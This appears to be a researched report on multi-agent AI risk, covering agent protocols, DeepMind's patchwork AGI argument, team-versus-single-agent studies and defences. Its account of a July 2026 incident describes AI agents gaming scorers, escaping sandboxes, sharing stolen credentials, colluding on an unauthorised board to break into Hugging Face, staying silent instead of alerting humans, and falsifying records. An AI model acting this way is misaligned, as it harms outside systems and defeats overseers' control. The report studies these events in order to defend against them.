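MCP has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the packages programmers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. That was up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier, and total downloads had passed 5 billion. Automated systems often download the same package again each time they test or rebuild a program, so there are far more downloads than programs.

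The number of published servers is another poor measure of use. On 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers but had install counts for only 24,806. The ten most installed accounted for about 65% of the 99 million measured installations over 30 days. A flaw in one of those ten could affect far more agents than a flaw in one of the thousands of rarely installed servers.

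Records of tool calls come closer to showing what agents do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls were 98 times as high in August as in January, and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation gives only the ratio, so the January level may have been low. Many of these calls are probably simple searches, such as checking a calendar before a meeting.

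The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. But an organisation can support a standard without using it much. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only five of 22 AI firms use A2A. Published agent cards show that agents are ready to receive tasks, but not whether they have received any. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* found 421 providers with published cards, of which 258 met the version 1.0 specification.

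In some confirmed cases, agents can assign tasks to other agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant Celia can hand long-running jobs to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat lets phone assistants start messages and calls through A2A, with two separate authorisations. These uses cross company boundaries, so they belong to the federated tier, but starting a phone call gives an agent much less power than controlling a payment system would.

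None of these figures measures how often one agent gives another a task, or how many agents a typical request passes through. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, only five of 67 production agents mainly served other software or other agents. That share may have risen since, and some agents now receive tasks through MCP, so A2A's figures wouldn't count them. The connections that Google DeepMind's patchwork AGI argument depends on are available, but there is little evidence yet that companies use them for long chains of delegated work.

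## Google DeepMind's argument that connected specialists could amount to AGI

If companies did start using these connections for long chains of delegated work, the network might be able to do things that none of its agents can do alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI could first appear this way. They define AGI as an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform.

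Most safety methods assume that one company builds an AGI and can test it before release. If a network of agents from many companies amounted to AGI, it would have no single developer and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues call this possibility patchwork AGI. They present it as a hypothesis about the future and don't claim that today's agents form such a network.

### From cheap specialists to a general network

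The argument starts with cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, a specialised model may still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with many specialised agents. They expect developers to put much of their effort into software that sends each task to the right agent.

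These agents would have different strengths because they would differ in their tools or in their scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and guides it through a task. Scaffolding built for tax returns, for instance, may make an agent better at tax but worse at other tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report, which may be too much for any single agent:

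1. Agent A, an orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce the report, although no member could do so alone. With more agents and more skills, the group could do more tasks. If it could eventually do nearly everything people routinely do, it would be generally intelligent by this definition.

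The agents also need a way to find each other and pass work along, which protocols such as MCP and A2A provide. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another.

People could supply whatever the agents still lacked. In the first version of the paper, Tomašev and colleagues give legal standing, established trust and a physical body as examples, and add that the people might not know what their work was for. A lawyer might sign a routine filing, for example, without knowing which larger plan it served. The revised version counts a network that relies on people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the people do narrow tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.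 Without that condition, almost any company that uses AI agents could qualify.

### Why nobody might notice

General capability could build up slowly as the network gains skills. It could also arrive suddenly, if the skills were already there but the orchestrators were bad at using them. A new orchestrator better at dividing tasks and choosing agents could then improve the whole network without any change to the other agents, so safety tests on those agents would give the same results before and after.

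Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing and monitoring groups of agents as well. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups can solve and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This requires records from many companies, which may not want to share them.

### Why cheap connections could end the delay

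How soon this could happen depends partly on transaction costs, meaning what it costs a company to deploy agents and connect them to others. While these costs are high, companies make few connections, which Tomašev and colleagues say delays the risk of general intelligence emerging from the network. If common standards brought the costs close to zero, companies might connect their agents so quickly that safety measures couldn't keep up.

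A made-up example shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose that, of the 90 possible links among ten agents, five would each save the company more than $20,000 a year, 70 would each save between $2,500 and $3,000, and 15 would each save less than $500. Cutting the yearly cost of a link from $20,000 to $5,000 would add no links, but a further cut to $2,000 would add 70.

Google DeepMind's argument is the clearest published statement of the view that narrow deployment only delays the risk. On this view, confined agents are safe partly because combining them is expensive, and that protection could disappear even if no company gives its own agent more authority.

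The technical cost of connecting agents seems to be falling, given that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits rose almost eightfold in a year. But a company that lets a supplier's agent into its systems also has to check the results, protect its data and settle who pays for mistakes, and a common message format does little to help with those tasks. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents to electricity and computers, which required firms to spend heavily on reorganisation before they saw the benefits. They don't estimate how cheap connections would have to become, or how many would be needed, for the network to amount to AGI.

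Some transaction costs are also safeguards. The phone call in the invoice example adds time and expense, but it stops the fraud. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding some costs back, for example through a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. The delay could therefore last longer where regulators or companies keep connections expensive.

### Whether teams gain abilities or only speed

Patchwork AGI requires a group of agents to be able to do things that a single agent can't. The financial report is weak evidence for this. If all four agents ran on the same general model, a single agent with all their tools could probably write the report too. The team would have authority that its individual members lacked, but it wouldn't be more competent than the model.

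In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same instructions and the same limit on total iterations.

The teams were of four kinds. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also discussed the task. The table gives the single agents' average score on each test and how much better or worse the teams did, as a percentage of that score.

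| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The large gain was on financial analysis, the task Tomašev and colleagues chose as their example, where centralised teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could look into regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations. A single agent covered these subjects one after another, and less thoroughly.

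The Minecraft tasks didn't divide up this way. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. The team had separate agents find the recipe and check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. It used up much of its budget on messages.

Part of the difference comes from how much of a job can be divided. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 80 of those hours can be divided among ten agents. The team needs 20 + 80/10 = 28 hours, and adding more agents could never bring that below 20. If only ten hours can be divided, the team still needs 91 hours, before counting coordination time. When there is a deadline, greater speed can also let a team do something a single agent couldn't, such as analysing a thousand filings before a market opens.

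Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, though they offer this as a practical rule rather than a law. From their measurements, teams also appear to have used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as single agents, so extra computation may explain some of the teams' gain in finance.

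### Why teams fail

Much of the difficulty is organisational. Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 annotated records of teams of AI agents from seven popular software frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026): system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Misalignment here mostly means poor communication and coordination, and doesn't imply that an agent has a secret goal.

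*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the study's first version, in which human experts examined five frameworks on 150 tasks. Agents ignored their assigned roles, repeated work, lost track of earlier messages and failed to check results properly. Clearer roles and better orchestration helped too little to solve these problems.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't remove all these failures, because capable agents can still fail in a badly organised team. This is a reason to doubt that general capability will emerge just because companies connect more agents. But it also supports one part of the patchwork argument, because if poor organisation is holding teams back, a much better orchestrator could let agents use abilities they already have.

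### Comparisons on equal budgets

A team makes many more model calls than a single agent that answers once, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same resources. It can use them to think for longer, or to answer several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single agent that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer repeatedly. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget.

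In one of the audited studies, a simple vote among five separate answers was more accurate than a debate among five agents. The vote was right 74.7% of the time and the debate 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. The debate's gain over a single answer may therefore not come from teamwork.

Other experiments from 2026 mostly agree:

- Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that teams can compete when one agent makes poor use of a long input, or when the team gets more computation.
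- In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic did 1.5 percentage points better than a single agent, which was well within chance. With two to three times the computation, the team only tied.
- *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite result. At a comparable cost, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers from a single agent, and a mixture of different models scored 2.7 points higher.

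*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which is also the closest to ordinary business use. It covered about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a second agent that used the database and a third that advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. It did worse even in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit.

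Part of this failure was specific to the team's design. The orchestrator never received the detailed descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. Their result shows that dividing a job can go badly wrong, but not that every team would do so poorly.

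### Why confined agents are a different case

Most of these experiments gave all the agents the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains that when every agent already has all the relevant evidence, messages between them can only help them use it better. If the evidence is divided among them, communication can make a problem solvable.

Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Even two agents who share their results have only a 50% chance of being right, but all three together can answer with certainty.

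But agents still have to share the right facts and combine them correctly. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments, agents with different pieces of evidence debated a four-option multiple-choice question and did worse than random guessing.

Companies divide information and tools between agents on purpose. Joining the agents in the invoice example doesn't make any of them better at reasoning, but it lets an incoming invoice redirect a payment. The experiments compare a team with one agent that has all the tools, but judging narrow deployment requires comparing the team with each of its restricted agents. The team clearly has abilities that those agents lack on their own.

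These experiments are good evidence that adding agents does not reliably create more intelligence, but they provide much less evidence about whether connected agents can get around limits on access.

### What newer models change

When Tomašev and colleagues wrote the paper, they noted that no single model or agent came close to having all the abilities AGI would need, and that most models could handle only software tasks that would take a person less than about three hours. The revised version still includes that figure, but it is out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models often complete on their own software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

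These models still have weaknesses, and completing long software tasks doesn't show that they can do every task people do. But the individual agents in the network no longer clearly fall short of general intelligence. Many "specialists", like most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied, are general models with narrow permissions, so a company that connects two of them may be joining systems that could each do both jobs.

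This makes the original route to AGI less important, because a single model may reach AGI before a network of weaker ones does. But it doesn't make the network safer, because connected agents would start out more competent and need less help from one another, so a smaller group with the right access might be enough to do serious harm.

Teams of agents could stay useful as models improve, because the 45% threshold applies to a particular task, and people will keep giving agents harder tasks. Kim and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI companies have since replaced, so it is still unknown whether newer models gain more from teamwork.

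### General capability and harmful goals

Even if a network could do any task, a takeover would also require something to direct those abilities towards gaining lasting control. In the experiments, researchers gave each team its goal and measured how well the team pursued it, so the results don't show whether a team would develop a goal of its own.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents might have aims that differ from those of its members, as a corporation can. A company can pursue growth for decades even if none of its staff care about growth, because its owners, managers and contracts keep it working toward that aim. A loose network of agents working for competing firms has nothing like this, and the paper offers no evidence that such a network has formed a lasting goal.

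A takeover wouldn't require every agent to share the goal, though. As Ngo warned about Drexler's services, a coordinator with its own goals could use all the others. If Agent D saw only a table of figures, it would analyse trends for a fraudulent scheme as readily as for an honest report. Agents that can see enough of the plan might refuse to help, or might report it, so the danger depends partly on how much each agent knows about the purpose of its work.

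*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that fail "competently" while pursuing their own goals. Most of the failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued are incompetent ones, which would hinder a takeover as much as they hinder writing a financial report. Better orchestration would remove that obstacle without improving the agents' goals.

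### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose placing agents in a controlled market protected by four layers of defence. They expect each layer to fail sometimes, and the layers work best together when they fail for different reasons.

| Layer | Examples | How it could protect the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Gated connections, verified identities, limits on roles, automatic halts | The market blocks an unverified sender from requesting a change of bank details |
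| Safety of each agent | Tests for alignment, resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown | The invoice reader rejects instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Monitoring and oversight | Tracking groups of agents, testing them with simulated attacks, investigating incidents | An overseer notices that many suppliers' accounts are changing at once |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, international standards | An insurer refuses cover unless an employee confirms new accounts |

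Like Drexler, Google DeepMind's researchers see an advantage in dividing the work, because people can regulate and record what passes between separate agents. With the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, though, overseers might see the agents' messages but not the plans behind them.

The first layer includes insulation, which would separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. This would limit the access a takeover needs, but it would also remove much of the reason for having the agents, since an invoice agent is useful only if it can eventually get an invoice paid.

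Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict the leakage problem, because every channel that makes the market useful can also let harmful actions or dangerous capabilities out. As a compromise, they suggest that people define and monitor each channel, and they recommend starting with narrow uses. They admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check their outputs. In the first version, they add that agents may act too fast for human checks to be practical if the market is to stay competitive.

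Competition may also favor less careful agents, because thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more. Customers will pay extra only if they trust the certificate or would bear some of the cost of an accident.

Companies are already connecting agents to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, so regulators would have to add much of this insulation to a network already in use. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need to be developed. Central control also has a weakness, because a powerful company or the network itself might capture the systems meant to police the network.

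### What 272 experts thought about multi-agent risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before Tomašev and colleagues published their paper, and the results appeared in June 2026.

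One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risk, which covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses among interacting agents. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, and 109 reported expertise in multi-agent risk.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from each of the 24 risks above 5% over five years, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for multi-agent risk was between 5% and about 10%, since it wasn't among the five risks that stayed above 10%. It also wasn't among the five with the highest expected severity if organisations took no new precautions.

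A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, but that isn't an estimate of the takeover hazard, because Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A market crash caused by trading agents could qualify even if people kept full control of them.

The written comments address loss of control more directly. One expert worried more about many AI systems coordinating once they had reached AGI than about the first AGI suddenly taking off. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. A third saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks and thought transparency and controls on individual systems could reduce the danger.

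The percentages are probably less reliable than the reasons behind them. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

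## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents meant to work alone

Researchers gave every group of agents in the team experiments its goal, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had put each agent in its own sandbox with its own exercise. About 1,200 of these agents began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

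Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI published a technical report, which also covers how it had trained the models, and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

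### The test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. Each agent had one exercise, a separate sandbox and a finite budget, although some budgets lasted for days. The agents could install software from a shared package repository, but OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another.

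About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on both models to measure everything they could do.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% can't be solved by exploiting the intended flaw, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

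### How one request became an organisation

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its exercise was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared package repository, so it left a short request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

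Agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, and others had been leaving each other notes during training since May. OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July after heavy use by agents had crashed it, and the rebuild erased the older messages. But the research model had been trained while those boards existed, and the rebuild didn't change what it had learned. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become much more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

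About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. This successor became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but its share fell from close to 20% to about 5% as other coordinators became busier. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

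The group also developed rules. Agents posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents published digital keys so that others could check who had written their messages. Some of the rules worked. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

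Some agents put their own exercises at risk for the group. The successor had certain agents recruit others whose budgets were nearly used up, to run experiments that would probably ruin the test subject's chances of passing. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent by telling it that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. Another agent agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the risk to its exercise outweighed what the others would learn.

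### The attack

The agents exploited weaknesses in shared software to get out of their sandboxes and, later, into Hugging Face.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 | The successor receives the founder's notes and begins assigning work |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shares them |
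| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds switch to the attack |
| 12 | Many agents stop running at about the same time, and activity drops |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects its agents to the attack |

Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

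OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The responders on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand how significant the communication was. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

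### What the agents were after

The main evidence about the agents' motives is the reasoning they write out as they work. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the program that would score their exercise, or access to it, and 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds cited a more general interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

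Many of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The accounts differ somewhat on the main motive. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, though they didn't have time to check these results closely. Both explanations concern passing a test, and neither report describes agents seeking lasting control of anything for its own sake.

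Even so, a small goal led the agents to search widely for access. Drexler's argument that a system with a bounded job has no use for extra resources holds only if the system can finish the job. An agent that can't finish, and isn't trained to give up, may find a use for almost any extra tool or credential, even though its goal is still bounded.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and occasionally that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. At least one refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some wrote that alerting someone wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Drexler argues that collusion is harder under certain conditions, one of which is that a single refusal exposes it. That condition didn't hold here, because an agent could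 refuse without any human finding out.

### What the group could do that one agent couldn't

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long run. One reason is that some experiments gave results only after the agent conducting them had stopped running, so only the other agents on the board could use them. The team experiments described earlier had no equivalent, because the members of each team shared one task and had no separate tasks to sacrifice.

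Wijk and colleagues also say it is hard to know without further experiments how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted. During the period they studied, the group of agents never found a general way to pass the impossible exercises, which was its main aim.

Coordination often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A group of agents kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. Agents made confident but wrong predictions about when their sandboxes would reset, and used them to persuade others to hurry. Some agents' experiments appear to have crashed their own runs.

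These problems resemble the failures that Cemri and colleagues found in ordinary teams of agents, but they did less to prevent a break-in than they would to prevent a good financial report. A report needs nearly every part to be right, while an attack can succeed if one attempt out of hundreds works. Suppose each of 300 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

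1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

With a message board, one agent can share what it finds with the other 299, so a group can be dangerous even if it is wasteful and badly organised.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million entries from the board. They estimate that this material covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. It was far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were analysing. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had also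 falsified parts of the record, in what appear to have been small tests.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour developed in training, or what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI is the main source on those subjects, and it has an interest in how people see the incident. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives or about what a single agent could have done.

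### What the limits on each agent achieved

The incident is good evidence against relying on narrow tasks alone. Each agent was assigned one exercise, but hundreds worked for days on projects that didn't belong to any single exercise. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four causes of the incident, along with cheating, persisting at impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it within six minutes to go ahead.

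Limits on running time didn't contain the work either, because each agent's notes and tools remained after it stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. The limits also helped the group, because agents near the end of their runs had little to lose and were easier to recruit for risky experiments.

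The agents in this attack are the closest known example of the kind of network described in Google DeepMind's patchwork AGI argument, though they were near-identical general models rather than specialists.

Other evidence supports the view that narrow deployment lowers the risk. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once. All 11 of the most important coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped by early that morning, and the attack lost momentum. The founder had passed on its work before its budget ran out. The agents that stopped on 12 July seem to have had no warning, so they probably had no chance to do the same. Cutting off many runs without notice may therefore disrupt a group more than giving each agent a budget it can plan around.

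But nobody has explained why these agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, so the stop isn't evidence that the budgets worked. Interest in the attack had also already fallen because it had produced little useful information about the scorer. The group then partly recovered. By 13 July another agent was coordinating work, and agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's package repository.

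The length of the runs is clearer evidence for step limits. OpenAI found that the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined. An agent that must stop after ten steps has much less time to get stuck, explore its surroundings and find others.

### How easily agents start to share work

Agents have improvised message boards elsewhere too. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) mentions a code repository at the UK AI Security Institute where agents left each other instructions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a public wiki with about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents used it to share answers and ways to get around restrictions.

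*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreated the first stage of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because the key they needed had gone to a different agent. Their settings listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 stuck agents read the board, and 11 posted a request for help, the first after about a minute. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

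In a version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 stuck agents still posted on the board. The rule wasn't enough to stop them, but we can't tell whether it had any effect, because that version also added a sentence about scoring. Asking for help was easy to reproduce, but no organisation formed in any version because the agents that held the keys never opened the board.

Training may affect whether agents collaborate. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents asked others for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The research model behind the real attack had been trained to do so.

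Agents can also combine their work without any request for help. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave four agents a place to store notes (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, 2026). The instructions described it as each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, one agent worked out 34, the other worked out 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326.

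In all 50 runs, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read notes that other agents had written. After the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents read such notes in only one run out of 50. When each agent had a private store, pairs of agents never solved the problem. Some other models never wrote down their half of the calculation, so their partners had nothing to find.

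This experiment most closely resembles a company's shared platform. The agents had no forbidden goal and didn't need to know that other agents were there. A shared store and a sensible instruction to double-check their work were enough to connect agents that had been given separate tasks. A company might add either one without thinking of it as a connection between agents.

### What would carry over to a company

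If a company ran several hundred agents on one platform, each with a single business task, its situation would differ from OpenAI's in several ways.

| OpenAI's test | The company's platform | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises with reduced safeguards | Ordinary work with the usual safeguards | Contact between agents is much less likely to lead to an attack |
| Many impossible exercises | Some jobs blocked by missing files, expired logins or conflicting rules | Agents can still get stuck and look for help |
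| Some runs lasting for days | Mostly short runs | Less time to find other agents, unless notes carry over |
| Near-identical frontier models | Often one model for many agents | Little protection |
| An AI company's research systems | Shared folders, databases and software stores | Communication is just as possible, but less within reach would help a takeover |

The difference in the type of work matters more for how much harm the agents could do than for whether they communicate. In the first message that OpenAI found in its repository, from May, an agent asked whether anyone had a protein database file that it needed for its training task but couldn't access. A company's agents could easily face the same problem with a missing contract or customer record.

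Using one model throughout the platform could make it easier for agents to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. They suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar exercises.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the safeguards in its released products, which consist of instructions and software, could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These tests measured attacks on infrastructure, so they don't show whether the safeguards would stop agents from sharing notes or taking on each other's goals.

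A 100-fold reduction may also be less comforting on a large platform, because a single agent can start a message board. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and that, without safeguards, each run has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised board. The company should then expect about one new board a day. If safeguards made this 100 times rarer, the chance of at least one new board over 250 working days would still be 92%. The company therefore also needs to stop a board from spreading once an agent has started one.

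Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend keeping each agent's stored data separate and logging anything agents share. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of test sandboxes, because a written rule against using them had failed. This separation, like the confirmation step that would have stopped the false invoice, doesn't depend on agents obeying instructions.

Companies should also give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't complete a task. ExploitGym gave no credit for correctly reporting that an exercise was impossible, and OpenAI identifies the lack of a safe way to stop as one of the causes of the incident. If an insurance-approval agent can't open a patient's record, it should be able to stop and send the case to a nurse.

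## One model behind many agents

Agents that can't exchange messages can still fail at the same time. Suppose 100 insurers each run an approval agent like the one described earlier, with no contact between the agents. If all 100 run on the same foundation model, and that model misreads a new kind of policy exclusion, they will all reject the same kinds of valid claims. An update to the model can also make them all fail at once if the new version handles some cases worse than the old one. So can a fault in software they all use, such as a popular server for connecting agents to databases.

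Agents rely on few model suppliers. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed frontier models, and most products in the AI Agent Index depend on three model families. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the firms that build a model, adapt it and use it each know only part of the supply chain, often because of commercial confidentiality. An insurer that buys agents from two suppliers as a precaution could therefore unknowingly get agents that run on the same model.

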